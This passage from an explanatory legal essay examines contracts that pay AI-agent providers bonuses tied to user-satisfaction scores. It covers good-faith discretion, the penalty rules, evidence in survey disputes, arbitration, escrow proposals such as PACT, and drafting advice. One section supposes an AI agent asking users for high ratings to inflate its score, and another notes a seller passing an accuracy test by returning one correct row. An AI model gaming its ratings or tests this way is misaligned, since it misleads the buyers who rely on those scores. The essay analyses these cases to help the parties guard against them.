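The position changes if the buyer has to make a judgment. A&O Shearman's *Limitation of contractual discretion and good faith* (2013) distinguishes the trust's right from a discretion that requires one party to assess something in both parties' interests. English courts imply a duty not to exercise that kind of discretion arbitrarily, capriciously or irrationally. A buyer that could set a bonus between $0 and $2,000 after reading the ratings and transcripts would probably owe that duty.

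The UK Supreme Court made this duty more demanding in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). BP had concluded that an officer who disappeared at sea had killed himself, so his widow would receive no death benefit under his contract. The court rejected BP's conclusion by three votes to two. A party that decides such a question must consider the relevant evidence, ignore irrelevant matters, and reach a result that a rational person could reach.

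An airline could therefore give its own reading of the transcripts more weight than the ratings, but it could not cut the bonus merely because it was over budget that month. A software provider may get somewhat less protection than BP's employee had, since judges may expect less of one company dealing with another.

American government agencies use a similar arrangement, the award-fee contract, for work that is hard to measure. Evaluators report on the contractor's performance, and an official decides how much of a fixed pool of money the contractor has earned. In *Burnside-Ott v. Dalton* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a contractor can challenge such a decision even if the contract bars disputes over it. But where the contract gives the official discretion, the contractor has to show that the decision was arbitrary or an abuse of that discretion, not just that another official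 would have paid more.

These rules suit a buyer who wants to treat ratings as one piece of evidence. They give the provider less certainty than a formula does. In ordinary disagreements about quality, the provider still depends mainly on the buyer wanting to keep working with it.

### Bonus or penalty

English courts refuse to enforce a penalty for breaking a contract. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court defined a penalty as a consequence of breach that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. The rule does not apply to money that a party hasn't earned.

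The running example is therefore safer if the contract describes the $2,000 as a bonus for reaching 85%. If the provider instead promised a score of 85% and owed $2,000 for missing it, a court could examine whether that amount was excessive. The court would probably accept it, since it is a fifth of one month's fee and an airline depends heavily on its customers. A clause that cancelled a year's fees after one score of 84.9% would be much harder to defend. Judges look at a clause's effect, so they may refuse to enforce an extreme penalty even if the contract calls it a bonus.

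The distinction also matters in American law. Under section 225 of the Restatement, a provider that misses a condition has not broken the contract unless it promised to meet that condition. Without such a promise, the buyer could withhold the bonus but not also claim compensation for the low score.

### The provider says that the buyer surveyed only angry users

Suppose the score for March is 80% and the buyer keeps the $2,000. The provider claims that the buyer sent the survey only to angry users. If the provider sued for the bonus, it would ordinarily have to prove that the score reached 85%, which it can't do.

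The provider can also rely on section 245 of the Restatement, which excuses the condition if the buyer's own breach contributed materially to the low score. The provider has to prove that the buyer had a duty to survey users fairly, broke it, and thereby affected the score. It does not have to prove that a fair survey would have reached 85%, but the buyer can defeat the claim by proving that a fair survey would have fallen short.

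The Restatement gives a similar example. The buyer of a factory owes the seller a $100,000 bonus if the first year's profits exceed a set amount, but resells the factory after six months to someone who dismantles it. If the resale broke the buyer's duty of good faith, the seller can claim the bonus unless the buyer shows that the profits would have been too low to trigger it.

The best evidence in the survey dispute would be the record of changes to the survey's settings. Suppose it shows that on 3 March one of the buyer's employees limited the survey to conversations the agent had handed over to human staff. That change would exclude most people whose problems the agent had solved.

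The buyer could respond by calling a random sample of March's users. If 249 of 300 gave a good rating, the score would be 83%, with a margin of error of about four points, so a statistician would not rule out a true score of 85%. But civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not, and on these figures there is roughly a four in five chance that a fair survey would have missed the target. The buyer might therefore win if the court trusted ratings collected by phone weeks later.

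The provider's case is weaker if the contract does not specify who receives the survey. The provider would then have to rely on the general duty of good faith, and the buyer might have had an honest reason for changing the recipients, such as wanting to learn why handovers were going badly. The case would be weaker still in England, where, as Jackson pointed out in the catering case, contract law has no general doctrine of good faith and the parties have to write the duty into the contract.

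### The buyer says that the agent begged for high scores

In another month, the score is 87.5% and the buyer refuses to pay because the agent asked users for high ratings. Section 245 applies when a party prevents a condition from being met, but not when a party meets it by improper means. The buyer therefore has to prove that the provider broke its duty of good faith or an express ban on asking for high ratings.

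Transcripts would make it easy to prove that the agent made the requests, but harder to establish how the requests affected the score. Suppose 200 of the 800 answers came from conversations with such a request, and 192 of those 200 were good. Without those 200 answers, the score is 508 out of 600, or 84.7%, which misses the target. But the agent may have asked only users who already seemed pleased and would have given a 5 anyway. The buyer would need to compare these users with similar ones whom the agent did not ask. If the contract excluded every rating that followed a banned request, neither side would have to estimate the effect.

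In both disputes, the parties would need five kinds of record:

- the survey's settings, with the date and author of each change
- a list of all users that month, marked to show who received a survey
- the original answers, before anyone excluded or adjusted any of them
- the transcripts of the conversations
- each version of the agent's instructions, with the dates it was in use

A firm that lacks the records it needs can ask a court to order the other firm to produce them, but that takes time and money. The catering case took eight days of trial with seven witnesses, followed by an appeal. Neither party to the running example would spend that much to contest $2,000, or even the $24,000 at stake over a year. Open Casebook remarks that "Self-help is typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit", and here self-help favours the buyer because it already has the money.

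Arbitration may be cheaper than court, and the parties can choose an arbitrator who understands surveys. They can also agree to have a survey specialist determine only the score, usually from documents, without a hearing. That would suit most disputes about a ratings bonus better than a full trial.

### Guidance and escrow schemes in 2026

The law firm Faegre Drinker warns in its March 2026 guide, *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents*, that companies still buy most AI agents under standard software contracts, which typically promise that the software will be available but not that it will do the job well. The firm lists customer satisfaction, error rates, accuracy and turnaround time among the missing measures. It suggests that the provider could instead sell a complete service and take responsibility for the result, as an outsourcing company does.

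The guide recommends targets that the parties can quantify and software that lets the buyer audit the agent's actions in detail. Standard contracts usually let the provider audit the customer, but not the reverse. This advice would help with the transcripts in a dispute over begging, but it does not address problems specific to a subjective target, such as who receives the survey or what happens if a party tampers with it.

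Some technical proposals try to avoid litigation by having a third party hold the money. Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, a draft submitted in September to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes such an arrangement for contracts between AI agents:

1. Both parties sign a contract that contains a digital fingerprint of the test for the finished work, so neither can later change the test unnoticed.
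2. The buyer deposits the price with a "facilitator", and the seller deposits a bond.
3. The seller delivers the work, and an independent verifier applies the test.
4. By default, the facilitator pays the seller only if the work passes. If it fails, the buyer gets the price back and can recover other losses from the bond.

The draft is better suited to checking a file than an opinion. It mentions scoring guides and juries, but defines only three checking methods: running an agreed test, narrowing a dispute to one step of a computation, and repeating the whole computation. In the running example, the parties could submit the 800 answers as the finished work and use a test that counts the 4s and 5s. That would settle the count, but not whether the survey reached the right users or whether the agent begged them for high marks.

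Sharma recognises a similar weakness in data-processing contracts. If a test checks only the percentage of correct rows in a file, a seller can pass by returning a single correct row and leaving out millions of others. The draft therefore requires such tests to also check for completeness. A survey test could check that every selected user received a questionnaire, but users could still choose not to answer it.

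The draft's formula for the bond is useful even without its software. If *P* is the payment, *q* is the chance that someone detects cheating, proves it and gets a decision in time, and the facilitator pays nothing before the check, the bond must be at least:

P × (1 − q) / q

In the earlier example of false ratings, *q* was 79%, so the formula gives a bond of about $530 for the $2,000 bonus. But if the buyer could prove only half of the cheating it found, *q* would fall to 39.5% and the bond would rise to about $3,060. Better records can save an honest provider money by reducing the deposit it has to make.

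The draft leaves the parties to find their own forum for disputes. It expires on 8 March 2027, and Sharma knew of no working system in which buyers, sellers and a facilitator exchanged messages under it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) handles subjective terms by letting the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict both accept as true. This makes the term easy to enforce, but the buyer then pays according to the model's opinion rather than the users'.

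### What to write into the contract

The cases support several drafting choices beyond defining the survey itself:

- **Whose judgment counts.** If the buyer has any discretion, the contract should specify whether its dissatisfaction must be reasonable or only honest. The parties to the factory contract left this to a standard form and ended up in court over it.
- **Near misses.** The parties should agree whether 84.9% rounds up to 85%. A payment that rises gradually with the score makes the question much less important.
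- **A spoiled survey.** If either party breaks the survey rules, an independent firm could survey a new random sample within 30 days, at the expense of the party at fault. Otherwise a court may have to guess what a fair survey would have found.
- **Limits on repeated deductions.** A cap for each fault would have prevented the £84,450 mousse. The contract should also specify what counts as proof of a repair.
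- **Prompt complaints.** Travers Smith's *Service levels* describes the hospital's conduct as an "ambush", in which a customer that wants to leave starts penalising minor faults to justify ending the contract. A buyer that has to report each problem within, say, ten working days can't save up old ones for this purpose.
- **The disputed money.** The buyer could pay the undisputed $8,000 on time and place the $2,000 with a third party until a survey specialist decides. Neither firm would then gain by delaying.
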